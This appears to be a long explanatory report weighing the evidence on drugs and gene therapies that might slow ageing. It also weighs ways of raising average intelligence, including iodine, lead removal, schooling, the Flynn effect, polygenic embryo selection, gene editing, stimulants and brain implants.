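The best evidence from mice comes from the Interventions Testing Program, which the US National Institute on Aging funds. Laboratories in Maine, Michigan and Texas run each experiment at the same time, using genetically varied mice so that the result does not depend on one inbred strain. A typical experiment compares more than a hundred treated mice of each sex with about twice as many untreated ones.

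| Treatment | Age at start | Median lifespan, females | Median lifespan, males |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapamycin (high dose) | 9 months | +26% | +23% |
| Acarbose, a diabetes drug | 4 months | +5% | +22% |
| 17α-estradiol, a weak form of oestrogen | 10 months | No change | +19% |
| Rapamycin with acarbose | 9 months | +28% | +34% |
| Metformin, a diabetes drug | 9 months | No change | +7%, which could be chance |
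| Resveratrol, a compound in red wine | 4 or 12 months | No change | No change |

Rapamycin blocks mTOR, a protein that prompts cells to grow when food is plentiful. Doctors already use it to stop patients from rejecting transplanted kidneys. In the programme's first rapamycin experiment, published in 2009, the mice started treatment at 20 months old, roughly equivalent to age 60 in a person. The age by which 90% of them had died still rose by 14% in females and 9% in males. A drug that works when started this late is much more useful than one that people must take from childhood.

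Based on such results, some researchers have suggested that people might gain 20 to 30 years, according to Newser's *Is First Person to Live to Be 150 Already Alive?* That assumes the same percentage gains would occur in people, and there are good reasons to doubt it. Most laboratory mice die of cancer, and rapamycin slows tumours, so part of the effect may come from treating one disease. Changes to the same biological pathways also tend to extend life less in longer-lived animals. *Why We Can Thrive past Seventy‐Five* notes that silencing a single gene can nearly double a worm's life. Mice without a working growth hormone receptor can live a third longer than normal. People with the same defect rarely get diabetes or cancer, but they do not seem to live longer than their relatives.

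### The same ideas in people

As of December 2026, nobody has shown that any drug slows ageing in people, six years after the RAND panel's median date for one that would add 50 years. Some of the most promising candidates have failed in trials:

- RTB101, a drug that acts on the same pathway as rapamycin, seemed to reduce respiratory infections in older people in an early trial. In 2019 a larger trial of about 1,000 people found no benefit.
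- UBX0101, meant to clear worn-out cells from arthritic knees, did no better than a placebo in a trial of 183 patients in 2020.
- Rapamycin itself, in a year-long trial published in 2025, did not significantly reduce the fat around healthy people's organs, which was the trial's main measure. Women on the higher dose did gain some muscle and reported less pain.

These trials were short, and none tested whether people lived longer. They are evidence against particular drugs for particular conditions, but only weak evidence against the idea that a drug could slow ageing. Small encouraging results also keep appearing. *Rapamycin could hold surprising clues to Alzheimer’s prevention* (The News International, December 2026) reported that rapamycin may improve blood flow in the brains of some people at higher risk of the disease. Griffin, a doctor who reviewed another small trial in *Can We Tune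 an Aging Immune System?* (2026), calls its result a tantalising clue but does not think it justifies giving rapamycin to healthy people.

### Making old cells behave like young ones

In 2006 Shinya Yamanaka found four genes that can turn an adult cell into something like an embryonic one. Switching them on for too long inside an animal makes cells lose their specialised identity and can cause tumours. Partial reprogramming means switching on some of the genes briefly, so that a nerve cell, for example, regains some youthful features but remains a nerve cell.

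In a 2024 study, the company Rejuvenate Bio used three of the genes to treat mice that were 124 weeks old. Their median remaining life rose by 109%, from about 9 weeks to 18.5, but this lengthened their total lifespan by only about 7%. In 2020, Sinclair's laboratory had used the same three genes to regrow damaged optic nerves in mice and restore some of their sight.

Life Biosciences, a company that Sinclair co-founded, is now testing this treatment in people under the name ER-100. American regulators cleared the trial in January 2026. National Geographic's *Are We on the Brink of Ending Aging?* (2026) describes how, that April, a man in his early seventies with advanced glaucoma, a disease that destroys the optic nerve, received an injection in his left eye. A harmless virus carries the three genes into the nerve cells, where they work only while the patient takes the antibiotic doxycycline,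 so doctors can turn them off by stopping the drug if something goes wrong.

The company reported its first results in October. After 56 days, none of the three patients had suffered a serious side effect, and two could detect fainter lights in parts of their field of vision, according to Life Biosciences' *Pipeline*. Both improved by more than 4 decibels at 28% or more of the points tested. The trial's safety board recommended tripling the dose for the next patients.

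This shows short-term safety in three people but only hints that the treatment works. Everyone knew who was receiving it, there was no untreated group, and scores on this test vary from day to day and can improve with practice. According to DeepTech's *返老还童”疗法首次用于人体！2名青光眼患者视野出现改善* (2026), the trial will include at most 18 people, 12 with glaucoma and 6 with another optic nerve disease, and it is still unclear whether the gains will last once patients stop the antibiotic.

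Even complete success would leave most of the body untreated. *World-first* (Ledford, 2026) reports that Matt Kaeberlein, who studies ageing, considers the eye a sensible place to start because a mistake there is less likely to be fatal. The main fear is cancer. The company's chief scientist said it was working on one disease at a time, not trying to rejuvenate the whole body. To do that, researchers would have to get the genes safely into many organs, find the right dose for each, and probably repeat the treatment, although the immune system often learns to attack the virus that carries the genes after the first dose.

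### Why trials of ageing drugs take so long

A lifespan experiment takes about three years in mice and would take decades in people, so researchers want a test that shows within months whether a drug is slowing ageing. The leading candidates are "ageing clocks", formulas that estimate a person's biological age from chemical marks on DNA or from proteins in the blood.

Nobody has yet shown that lowering a clock's reading makes people live longer. *Rentosertib puts aging clocks to the clinical test* (Garth, 2026) reports on a trial of rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring, in which six protein clocks gave patients younger readings after treatment. The drug might have slowed ageing, or it might only have made sick people less sick. Such measures have misled doctors before. In the 1980s doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because these predicted death.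 When a trial compared two of these drugs with a placebo, patients taking the drugs died at more than twice the rate of those taking the placebo.

Without a reliable ageing clock, researchers have to count deaths or illnesses. A drug that cut death rates by 10% would add a little over a year of life, but a trial would need about 25,000 people aged around 70 to detect that effect reliably within five years. Researchers have designed a smaller trial of metformin that would count new diseases as well as deaths in about 3,000 people, but they struggled for years to fund it, partly because no company can expect much profit from a cheap generic drug.

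A much stronger drug would be easier to test. If a drug halved death rates, adding about eight years of life, a five-year trial of about 700 people would detect the effect. If such a drug existed today and its trial began in 2027, the result would come in about 2032, when Kurzweil expects medicine to reach escape velocity.

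## Raising average intelligence through health and schooling

In the 1960s, the RAND panels and Kahn and Wiener expected drugs, genetic control and links to computers to raise people's intelligence. Average scores on intelligence tests were already rising without any of these, and in most countries they kept rising for decades. The likely causes included better food, fewer infections and longer schooling.

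### What an IQ score measures

An IQ test consists of problems such as continuing a number series, explaining words or rotating shapes mentally. The publisher converts the number of right answers into an IQ by giving the test to a large sample of the population, setting that sample's average at 100, and scaling the results so that one standard deviation is 15 points. About two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115. An IQ is a position relative to other people, so someone who scores 120 is not 20% more intelligent than someone who scores 100.

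Publishers periodically repeat this with a new sample, which is called re-norming, because old norms stop describing the current population. Suppose the average ten-year-old answered 40 questions correctly in 1980 and 44 in 2000. Both scores equal an IQ of 100 by the norms of their own year, but a score of 44 would equal an IQ above 100 by the 1980 norms. In the United States, the law forbids executing people with an intellectual disability, so a few extra points from outdated norms can affect whether a defendant can be executed.

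Re-norming hides any rise in performance, so researchers look for it by giving the same people an old and a new version of a test, or by giving one test to successive generations. Giangrande, Womack and colleagues (2026) used both methods in *To g or Not to g?*, which covered 1,187 American twins tested as children between 1957 and 1999. They found a rise of about three points a decade when they compared generations.

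### The Flynn effect

The rise in average IQ scores is called the Flynn effect after James Flynn, a political scientist in New Zealand. In 1984 Flynn reported that Americans had gained almost 14 points between 1932 and 1978. Three years later he reported gains of 5 to 25 points within a generation in 14 countries.

Pietschnig and Voracek (2015), in *One Century of Global IQ Gains*, combined results from almost four million people in 31 countries. Between 1909 and 2013, scores rose by an average of 2.8 points a decade, but the pace varied a great deal:

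| Period | Gain per decade, in IQ points |
|---|---|
| Early twentieth century | 0.8 |
| 1920s to 1935 | 7.2 |
| 1935 to 1947 | 2.1 |
| 1947 to 1976 | 3.0 |
| 1976 to 2013 | 2.3 |

These gains are too large to reflect equal gains in general ability. At 2.8 points a decade, the average person of 1909 would score about 71 by the norms of 2013, close to the usual threshold for intellectual disability. Nearly half the population of 1909 would fall below that threshold, which is an implausible rate of disability.

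People who do well on one kind of test tend to do well on others. Psychologists call the ability that seems to explain this the general factor, or *g*. Differences in gains between tests also suggest that *g* does not account for the whole rise in scores. If it did, scores should have risen most on the tests that measure it best. Pietschnig and Voracek found instead that scores rose by 4.1 points a decade on reasoning tests and by 2.1 on tests of knowledge, which they classed as the better measure of *g*. Some of the rise may also come from people guessing more often on multiple-choice questions.

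Some psychologists therefore call the gains "hollow". Giangrande and colleagues also found that the gains did not match *g* closely, but they reject the label. They point out that the damage from iodine deficiency or a brain injury doesn't track *g* exactly either, yet nobody dismisses such damage as unimportant. This seems right, but it means a forecast of higher scores should specify which abilities will improve.

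### The reversal in Norway

Norway has given the same test to its male conscripts since 1954. In *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused*, Bratsberg and Rogeberg (2018) studied the scores of men born between 1962 and 1991. Average scores rose up to the 1975 birth year and then fell.

One proposed explanation for the decline in Norwegian IQ scores was that less intelligent parents were having more children and passing on their genes. Bratsberg and Rogeberg tested this by comparing brothers, and explain their reasoning in *Norwegian IQ scores are falling* (2019). If the decline came from which families had the most children, it would appear between families but not within them, because being born later does not give a brother worse genes. They adjusted for the tendency of later-born children to score slightly lower, and for missing scores, since men without a score tended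 to have low-scoring brothers. After these adjustments, the trend within families matched the trend between them, both when scores were rising and when they were falling.

This is strong evidence that something in the environment caused both trends, but it doesn't identify what. The test itself may be part of the explanation. Nordmo, Norrøne and Lang-Ree (2025), in *Reevaluating the Flynn effect, and the reversal*, found that the decline came mainly from the word and number questions and did not reflect a fall in the general factor. A young man today may never have seen some words that were common in 1954, and he probably does less arithmetic by hand.

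### Evidence from other countries

Test scores have also fallen outside Norway. *The secular trend of intelligence test scores*, a study of Danish men, cites a review that found declines in seven European countries. Oberleiter, Patzl and colleagues (2024) found that German students' scores on reasoning with figures fell by about five points between 2012 and 2022. Science Norway describes a study of nearly 400,000 American adults tested between 2006 and 2018, in which scores fell most among those aged 18 to 22. The American participants volunteered to take the test online, so the kind of person who took part may have changed over the period.

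Test scores are still rising in other groups. *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g* (Andrzejewski, Oberleiter and colleagues, 2024) reports that Austrians' scores rose in every area tested between 2005 and 2018. It also describes an apparent decline in France that disappeared on reanalysis, because some questions had worked differently for the two groups being compared. SHARE-ERIC's *Europe's older adults are getting smarter each generation* reports that among 128,000 Europeans aged 50 and over, verbal fluency improved by about four points a decade between 2005 and 2022, and basic numeracy by less than one. These gains shrank considerably once the researchers allowed for age and schooling.

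Evidence on attention only weakly supports the popular idea that smartphones explain falling scores. *No Age of Inattention* (Pietschnig et al., 2026) compared Austrian adults tested in the early 2000s with similar adults tested in 2025. Selective attention had improved by the equivalent of about two IQ points, while sustained attention may have declined by about four.

The largest review so far, *Domain-specific patterns of the Flynn effect*, covers more than 3,000 changes in test scores between 1909 and 2025. Depending on the ability, the trend ranged from a loss of 1.1 points a decade to a gain of 3.0. No single figure can therefore describe the change in "intelligence", and a forecast that extends the average trend combines abilities whose scores may move in opposite directions.

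### What iodine, lead and schooling do

Researchers have measured the effects of some specific changes directly, which gives a forecaster firmer evidence than the overall trend:

| Change | Type of study | Difference in IQ points |
|---|---|---|
| Iodine for pregnant women in deficient areas | Two randomised trials | About 10 |
| Enough iodine in pregnancy, compared with too little | Following mothers and children | About 8 |
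| Blood lead of 2.4 instead of 10 micrograms per decilitre | Following seven groups of children | About 4 |
| Starting school a year earlier | Comparing children born either side of the entry date | 5.2 |
| One more compulsory year of school | Comparing people before and after a change in the law | 2.1 |
| One more year of education | Adjusting for an earlier IQ score | 1.2 |

The body needs iodine to make thyroid hormones, which guide the development of a baby's brain before birth. In the 1960s Peter Pharoah and colleagues injected iodised oil into people from alternate families in a severely iodine-deficient part of Papua New Guinea. Of 534 children later born to untreated mothers, 26 had cretinism, a severe disability caused by lack of iodine. Of 498 children born to treated mothers, 7 had it, and 6 of those 7 mothers were already pregnant when injected. The IQ figures in the table come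 from a 2013 review by Karim Bougma and colleagues, which covered children up to the age of five.

The evidence on lead is less direct, because nobody can ethically expose children to it at random. In 2005 Bruce Lanphear and colleagues combined seven studies of 1,333 children followed from infancy, and allowed for factors such as the mother's IQ and home quality. The first few micrograms per deciliter of blood did the most harm, and going from 10 to 20 lowered IQ by only about two more points. Removing lead from a child's blood later doesn't seem to help. In an American trial of 780 young children, a drug lowered their blood lead but did not raise their test scores. Forecasts should therefore count IQ gains only for children who will avoid exposure.

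*How much does education improve intelligence?* (Ritchie and Tucker-Drob, 2018) combined 42 datasets covering more than 600,000 people. The largest estimate, 5.2 points, compares children of almost the same age on either side of the school-entry cut-off date. It needs the most caution because many of those tests covered school subjects and no study had checked whether the advantage lasted into adulthood. The estimate from changes in schooling laws is more useful for forecasting. It includes data from Norway, where the government raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine at different times in different areas, and each extra year added about 3.7 points to men's scores at around age 19.

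Here too, the gain may be in particular skills. *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* examined Scots who had taken one test at age 11 and several more at about 70. Those with more education did better on some of the later tests than their childhood scores predicted, but the pattern of gains did not fit a rise in *g*.

### From one child to a national average

To predict the effect on a country, a forecaster also needs to know what share of children the change will reach. In a hypothetical country, 40% of babies are born to mothers who lack iodine. If iodised salt reaches three-quarters of those mothers and each child reached gains 8 IQ points, the average across all babies rises by 2.4 points.

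1. The salt helps 0.40 × 0.75 = 30% of babies.
2. The average for all babies born after the change rises by 0.30 × 8 = 2.4 points.
3. Older people gain nothing. After 20 years, if those born since the change make up 35% of the population, the national average has risen by 0.35 × 2.4, or about 0.8 points.
4. The national average goes on rising as older generations die, until it is 2.4 points higher. Then the gain stops.

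Even the full gain is smaller than one decade of the Flynn effect. The economists James Feyrer, Dimitra Politi and David Weil estimated a larger effect for the United States, where companies began selling iodised salt in 1924: a rise of about 15 IQ points in the most deficient quarter of the population, or almost 4 points nationally. Their evidence was indirect. They had no individual test scores, so they relied on how often the army assigned recruits to its air force, which took more of the high scorers.

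### What a forecaster could have said in 1950 and 1990

The best-known forecast of average intelligence available in 1950 got the direction of change wrong. In 1937 the British psychologist Raymond Cattell predicted that the average would fall by about a point a decade, because people with low scores had more children. But when he tested ten-year-olds in Leicester in 1949, their average was just over a point higher than that of ten-year-olds there in 1936. The American rise was larger, with the typical soldier of the Second World War scoring higher than about five in six soldiers of the First. Pietschnig and Voracek note that researchers at the time mostly attributed such rises to statistical artefacts or unrepresentative samples.

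A forecaster who believed the rise was real could have predicted that it would continue, but not how large it would be. Extending the pace of 1935 to 1947 would have given a gain of about 10 points by 2000, and extending the earlier pace would have given 36. The actual gain was about 13. Because no mechanism behind the trend was known, forecasters had no good way to choose between the two estimates.

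By 1990 a forecaster could have made much better predictions about particular causes. Fewer than one in five households in the developing world used iodised salt, and world leaders set a goal that year of virtually eliminating iodine deficiency by 2000. They missed it, but about 70% of households used iodised salt by then. A forecaster could have multiplied the number of iodine-deficient births by the expected coverage, as in the invented country. The effect of lead was even easier to predict because much of the change had already happened. As the United States phased out leaded petrol, the average level in young children's blood fell from 15 micrograms per decilitre in the late 1970s to under 4 by about 1990. Scott Grosse and colleagues later estimated that this decline and its continuation through the 1990s had raised children's IQs by 2 to 5 points.

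Extending the overall trend from 1990 would have given the wrong forecast for Norway. At three points a decade, men born in 1991 should have scored almost five points higher than men born in 1975, but they scored lower. One reason to expect at least a slowdown is that the known causes of improvement will be used up once every mother has enough iodine and every child finishes school. *Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training in the Nordic Countries* reports that Danish gains between the 1950s and the 1980s were greatest among low scorers, as one would expect if much of the rise came from removing disadvantages.

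This can explain why scores stopped rising, but not why they fell. The young Americans whose scores fell most had grown up with far less exposure to lead than their parents. Removing lead probably helped them, so something else must have outweighed that benefit, unless the fall came from changes in who took the test. A forecaster who correctly predicts the effect of a health measure can therefore still be wrong about the national average.

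### Gains beyond good health and schooling

Removing known harms would still bring large, predictable gains. In 2020 UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, estimated that up to 800 million children had at least 5 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood. If a country cuts exposure well below that level, children born afterwards should score a few points higher on IQ tests than they otherwise would have. When these gains arrive depends mainly on when governments act against sources such as battery recycling and contaminated spices.

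Nobody has comparable evidence that the intelligence of healthy, well-schooled people can be raised much further. Iodine supplements stop helping once people have nearly enough iodine. In a trial published in 2017, 832 mildly deficient pregnant women in India and Thailand took either iodine or a placebo. At age five or six, the children whose mothers took iodine had no higher IQs than the others.

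More schooling is also an uncertain way to raise intelligence. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob knew of no rigorous study of whether the gains from successive years add up, and thought they would probably diminish, so 12 years of school at 3 points a year may not add 36 points. At university level there may be no gain at all. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* identifies a weakness in the estimate of 1.2 points, which relies on adjusting for an earlier test. Every test has some error, so two teenagers with the same score can differ in ability. If the more able one is more likely to go to university, the later difference between them will look like an effect of the degree.

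Direct training has done no better. In a 2010 study by Adrian Owen and colleagues, 11,430 people practised computerised brain-training tasks for six weeks. They improved at those tasks but not at other tests, even closely related ones. A forecast that average IQ in a healthy, well-schooled country will rise by another 15 points is therefore speculation, unless genetic or technical methods can achieve what health and schooling have not.

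## Embryo selection, gene editing, drugs and brain implants

Embryo selection is the only genetic method of raising intelligence that parents can already buy. According to Carmi Lab's *Questions and answers on our paper*, clinics have spent over two decades testing embryos for missing chromosomes and for single mutations that cause severe disease. Some companies now also estimate each embryo's future IQ. Researchers can roughly calculate the expected gain from selection, which is a few IQ points. Nobody can yet make such an estimate for large-scale gene editing or for implants in healthy brains.

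### How a polygenic score ranks embryos

A polygenic score predicts a trait by adding up the small effects of many gene variants. Researchers build one for IQ and apply it to embryos as follows:

1. They collect DNA and test results from hundreds of thousands of people, and estimate how much the average result changes with each copy of each variant.
2. For a new person, they multiply each variant's estimated effect by the number of copies the person carries, and add up the results.
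3. They check the score on people outside the original group. If its correlation with IQ is *r*, it explains a share *r*² of the differences between people.
4. A fertility clinic removes a few cells from each embryo created by in vitro fertilisation (IVF). A laboratory reads the DNA, a company calculates the scores, and the parents choose which embryo to transfer first.

A genetic score can usefully predict intelligence by adding up many tiny effects. Scientific American's *The Myth of the Designer Baby* correctly objects that intelligence has no major genetic markers, but such a score doesn't need them.

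### Calculating the gain

The gain is the difference between the expected IQ of the top-scoring embryo and the average for all the couple's embryos. It is roughly:

15 × √(1/2) × *r* × *i*

One standard deviation of IQ is 15 points. The √(1/2) accounts for full siblings having half as much genetic variance among them as the whole population. The last term, *i*, is how far above the average the highest of *n* random draws from a bell curve is expected to be, in standard deviations. It is 1.16 for five embryos and 1.54 for ten.

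If a genetic score explains 5% of the differences in IQ, its correlation with IQ (*r*) is 0.224, and choosing the highest-scoring of ten embryos gives a gain of about 3.6 points. Choosing from a thousand embryos would only about double the gain, because the selection intensity (*i*) grows very slowly with the number of embryos.

*Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (Karavani, Zuk and colleagues, 2019) tested this kind of formula by simulating embryos from the DNA of real adults. With a score that explained 4.3% of the differences in IQ, the gain was about 3 points from ten embryos and 2.5 from five. Five is the more realistic number, since a typical IVF cycle produces three to eight viable embryos. The number falls further with the woman's age, because about 35% of embryos have the wrong number of chromosomes when she is 35, and 60% when she is 40.

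The best embryo may also fail to implant, and the parents then have to use the next one. Scores often predict differences between siblings less well than differences between people from different families. A child of well-educated parents inherits their genes and grows up in their home, so a score can pick up some of the effect of the home. Embryos from one couple would all grow up in the same home, so that effect doesn't help the parents choose between them. According to a summary of *Polygenic Score Prediction Within and Between Sibling Pairs*, about half of the scores' power to predict cognitive and educational results came from differences between families.

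With some illustrative figures, the 3.6 points shrink quickly:

| Assumption added | Expected gain, in IQ points |
|---|---|
| Ten usable embryos, *r*² = 0.05 | 3.6 |
| Only five usable embryos | 2.8 |
| Half of all transfers fail, so parents move down the ranking | 1.6 |
| The score is only three-quarters as strong within families | 1.2 |

Parents who also want a tall or healthy child have to give up part of the gain. If they give equal weight to four unrelated traits, the gain in each is half what it would be if they selected for that trait alone.

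These are averages, and any one child's result is very uncertain. In an example from Karavani and colleagues, average parents choose among ten embryos using a much better score, one that explains 15% of the differences in IQ. The selected child's expected IQ is about 106, but the chance that it will be below 100 is still about one in four. Karavani and colleagues also studied height in 28 large families with grown children. The child with the highest score for height was the tallest in only 7 families, and was shorter than the family average in 5.

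### Forecasts and company claims compared

Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo selection for cognitive enhancement*, expected embryo selection to have significant but probably not drastic effects over the next 50 years. They calculated that choosing the best of ten embryos could add 11.5 IQ points. That requires a genetic score that explains about half of the differences in IQ, and no score has come close. The writer Gwern Branwen, in the online analysis *Embryo selection*, used a more realistic limit of about a third and calculated a gain of 9 points. Branwen estimated that the best score available in 2016 would add about 3 points.

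Karavani and colleagues pointed out that the gain rises with the square root of the share of differences a score explains, so a score that explained four times as much would double the gain to about 6 points. This was a useful conditional forecast, and its condition has nearly been met. *Within-family validation of a new polygenic predictor of general cognitive ability* reports that a score owned by the company Herasight explains 16.4% of the differences on a short reasoning test, nearly four times the 2019 figure.

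Orchid Health calculates only health risks for embryos, Herasight also predicts IQ and height, and Nucleus Genomics offers still more traits, including left-handedness, according to a 2026 WYSU radio report. Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* reports that Herasight claimed a gain of 6 to 9 IQ points in 2025. In September 2026 Nucleus advertised a gap of 14.3 points between the best and worst of ten embryos. But parents who don't select can expect an average embryo, so the gain from selection is the top embryo's lead over the average. By Nucleus's own method, that lead is only about 7.2 points, according to Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ*.

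| Source | Share of IQ differences the score explains | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Shulman and Bostrom, 2014 | About 50%, hypothetical | 11.5 points from ten embryos |
| Karavani and colleagues, 2019 | 4.3%, measured | 3 points from ten embryos |
| Herasight, 2025 | 16.4%, measured in unrelated people | 6 to 9 points |
| Nucleus, 2026 | 19%, claimed within families | 7.2 points from ten embryos |

Nucleus's arithmetic is right, since the formula gives 7.1 points for a share of 19%, but the 19% is in doubt. In *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* (The Infinitesimal), the geneticist Sasha Gusev cites a large sibling study as evidence that even a perfect score of this type could explain only 14% within families. That would limit the gain from ten embryos to about 6 points, less than the average 8-point difference between one person's scores on a test taken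 twice, a month apart.

Herasight's score fits under this ceiling. According to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability*, it keeps about 88% of its predictive strength within families, so it would explain about 13% there. Nucleus's score exceeds the ceiling, but the ceiling is an estimate that leaves out rare variants, and it could also be too low if the tests in the sibling study were unreliable. Until independent researchers test the Nucleus score on new families, 4 to 6 points from ten usable embryos is a more defensible estimate than 7. Most couples would have fewer embryos and gain less. These figures are for people of European ancestry, and scores usually predict less well in other populations.

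On 11 September 2026 the National Advertising Division, the American advertising industry's self-regulator, recommended that Nucleus change or drop some of its claims. It found that Nucleus had not shown it could accurately identify which embryo would have the highest IQ as an adult. Nucleus said it would appeal. Selecting embryos by their scores could still produce a real gain on average, just as the height scores in the 28 families had some value although they usually missed the tallest child.

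Nobody has yet measured the adult IQs of children selected in this way, but the sibling tests are decent evidence because chance determines which of a parent's variants each sibling inherits.

### Why the population average barely moves

If 1% of babies gain five IQ points each, the average for that year's births rises by 0.05 points. The Flynn effect added that much about every two months in the twentieth century. About 2.6% of American babies born in 2023 were conceived through IVF, so even if all of them had gained five points, the average would have risen by only 0.13 points.

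The effect at the top of the range is also small. Five extra points would nearly triple a child's chance of scoring above 145, but if only 1% of children received them, the number of children scoring that high would rise by about 2%.

To add three points to the average, parents would have to select embryos for 60% of births. Most fertile couples would therefore have to conceive through IVF instead of sex. Many countries also forbid using IVF this way. When Karavani and colleagues reviewed the rules in 2019, Britain allowed embryo testing only for listed conditions, much of Europe allowed it only for a high risk of serious disease, and China and Israel did not allow it for traits. The United States had no such restriction, but American doctors may still be reluctant to offer such selection. In December 2025, the American Society for Reproductive Medicine advised that polygenic screening was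 not ready for clinical use and that selecting for intelligence was outside the scope of reproductive medicine.

### Eggs and sperm from ordinary cells

Couples could choose from many more embryos if scientists could turn skin or blood cells into eggs. Scientists would first return the cells to an embryo-like state, as Yamanaka did, and then guide them through the stages of egg development. Choosing the best of ten embryos would gain 6.5 points, the best of a hundred about 11, and the best of a thousand about 14, assuming that the score used to rank them explains 16% of the differences and that no embryos are lost.

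In 2016 Japanese researchers bred healthy, fertile mice from eggs they had made out of skin cells. Researchers using human cells have reached only the early stages of egg development this way. They have yet to show that the method can produce a mature human egg with normal chromosomes, and then a healthy child. Confirming that the child was healthy would take years, because some faults might appear only as the child grew.

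British law does not allow clinics to start a pregnancy with laboratory-made eggs or sperm. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would probably have to approve their use. Shulman and Bostrom thought this technology could let embryo selection produce very large changes, and that conclusion follows if the technology works. The mouse results are good evidence that it is possible in mammals, but they aren't enough to predict when it might work in people.

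### Repeated selection in the laboratory

Laboratory-made eggs and sperm could also allow several generations of selection before anyone is born. Scientists would create embryos, pick the highest-scoring ones, grow stem cells from them, turn those cells into new eggs and sperm, and combine them to make the next set of embryos. A human generation takes 20 to 30 years, but each of these cycles might take months. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that five rounds of choosing one embryo in ten could raise IQ by up to 65 points.

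That figure is much less reliable than the one for a single round. Most variants in a score have no effect themselves but lie close to one that does. Neighbouring stretches of DNA usually pass to a child together, so the score works for ordinary families, but each extra generation separates more of them. Cells also pick up mutations while growing in a dish. Researchers calibrated the scores on ordinary people, so nobody knows whether the effects would still add up in an embryo with far more favourable variants than anyone has had.

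Farm animals provide the best precedent. Breeders have made rapid progress by choosing young bulls by their DNA instead of waiting to see how their offspring turn out. But Karavani and colleagues note that selection for production has also caused serious health problems in dairy cattle and broiler chickens. Selection could plausibly have similar side effects in people, since some variants linked to higher IQ are also linked to autism and anorexia.

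No one has yet demonstrated a complete cycle with human cells, from embryo to stem cell to working egg and back to a healthy embryo. A forecast of 65 points therefore depends on an unproven technology working several times in a row. The legal obstacles are the same as for laboratory-made eggs.

### Editing many genes at once

Embryo selection can only choose among the gene combinations that two parents produce, while editing could in principle add variants that neither parent has. In *Heritable polygenic editing*, published in *Nature* in January 2025, Peter Visscher and colleagues calculated that changing about ten variants per disease could greatly reduce an edited person's risk of Alzheimer's disease, schizophrenia, type 2 diabetes or heart disease. In an accompanying commentary, Shai Carmi, Henry Greely and Kevin Mitchell called embryo editing against disease unsafe and unproven.

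Much of the dispute is about whether anyone knows which variants to change. Editing a variant that lies close to the causal one would do nothing. Visscher and colleagues assumed that researchers would identify the causal variants and that the effects of these variants would add up. The critics doubted both assumptions. They also warned that one variant can affect several traits, so lowering the risk of one disease might raise the risk of another.

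Intelligence is a harder target than the diseases in the paper, some of which have a few variants with large effects. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each edit to a causal variant adds 0.2 IQ points, so 50 such edits add 10. If only three in ten of the chosen variants are causal, the expected gain falls to 3 points. And if each edit has an independent 1% chance of causing damage, the chance that all 50 are harmless is only about 60%.

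Scientists can already make many edits in animals. In 2023 researchers described pigs with 69 edits, bred as kidney donors. But 59 of those edits disabled copies of the same kind of virus. The researchers also edited cultured cells and then cloned the pigs from cells that had turned out well, and doctors can't ethically create a child that way. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the first gene-edited babies. Although he targeted only one gene, he did not produce the exact change he wanted. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

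Researchers therefore still have to show that they can make dozens of precise edits in every cell of a human embryo without making any harmful ones. Britain and many other countries prohibit starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo. Since 2015 the US Congress has barred the FDA from reviewing applications to do so.

### Drugs that sharpen healthy minds

Some students and office workers take prescription stimulants in the hope of thinking better. In 2020 Carl Roberts and colleagues combined trials in which healthy volunteers took one of these drugs and then did mental tests. Modafinil, a drug for excessive sleepiness, improved performance by 0.12 standard deviations on average, and methylphenidate, sold as Ritalin, by 0.21. On an IQ scale those gains would be about 2 and 3 points. Dextroamphetamine had no clear effect. The drugs improved particular skills, such as recall and sustained attention,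 and the trials measured these effects shortly after a dose.

The results were worse in a 2023 study that used a harder task. Elizabeth Bowman and colleagues gave 40 volunteers one of these three drugs or a placebo, then asked them to pack the most valuable set of items into a knapsack with a weight limit. People on the drugs spent longer on the problem and tried more combinations, but they worked less systematically and their choices were less valuable on average.

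Modafinil is more clearly useful to people who have not slept, which makes it more like strong coffee than the lasting intelligence drug the RAND panel imagined in 1964. Nobody has shown that any drug lastingly raises healthy people's intelligence across a range of tests. Regulators have approved the existing drugs only for conditions such as narcolepsy and attention deficit disorder, and a company wanting to sell one to healthy people would have to prove that its benefits outweighed risks such as dependence and lost sleep.

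### What brain implants can do

Brain implants can already restore some lost abilities. More than a million people have received cochlear implants, which turn sound into electrical signals in the nerve from the ear. Other implants read signals from the brain. In 2024 researchers in California described a man who could barely speak clearly because of motor neurone disease. Surgeons placed 256 electrodes in the part of his brain that controls speech. When he tried to talk, a computer identified the sounds he intended and turned them into words, with about 97% accuracy at roughly 32 words a minute. That year the company Neuralink implanted its device in its first patient, a paralysed man who used it to move a cursor and play chess.

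These patients benefit enormously, but healthy people would gain little because they can already speak at about 150 words a minute and move a cursor by hand. The implants transmit a person's intentions, such as the chess player's moves, but don't improve the thinking behind them.

A faster link to a computer would do little to extend the mind, despite enthusiasts' claims, if the bottleneck is inside the brain rather than in the connection. In a 2024 paper, Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated that people process only about 10 bits of information a second in tasks such as typing and playing video games, although their senses take in vastly more.

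Memory experiments come closer to improving thinking. In 2018 Youssef Ezzyat and colleagues worked with 25 epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. A computer detected signs that a patient was about to fail to memorise a word, then briefly stimulated the brain. With stimulation, patients were about 15% more likely to recall words. This was a modest gain on one task, and epilepsy may already have impaired the patients' memory.

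No one has shown that a healthy person reasons better with an implant than with an ordinary computer, and researchers seem unlikely to get permission to test this. Implant surgery can cause bleeding or infection. Ethics committees accept that risk for people who can't move or speak, but a healthy volunteer would have much less to gain.

### Objections that could affect adoption

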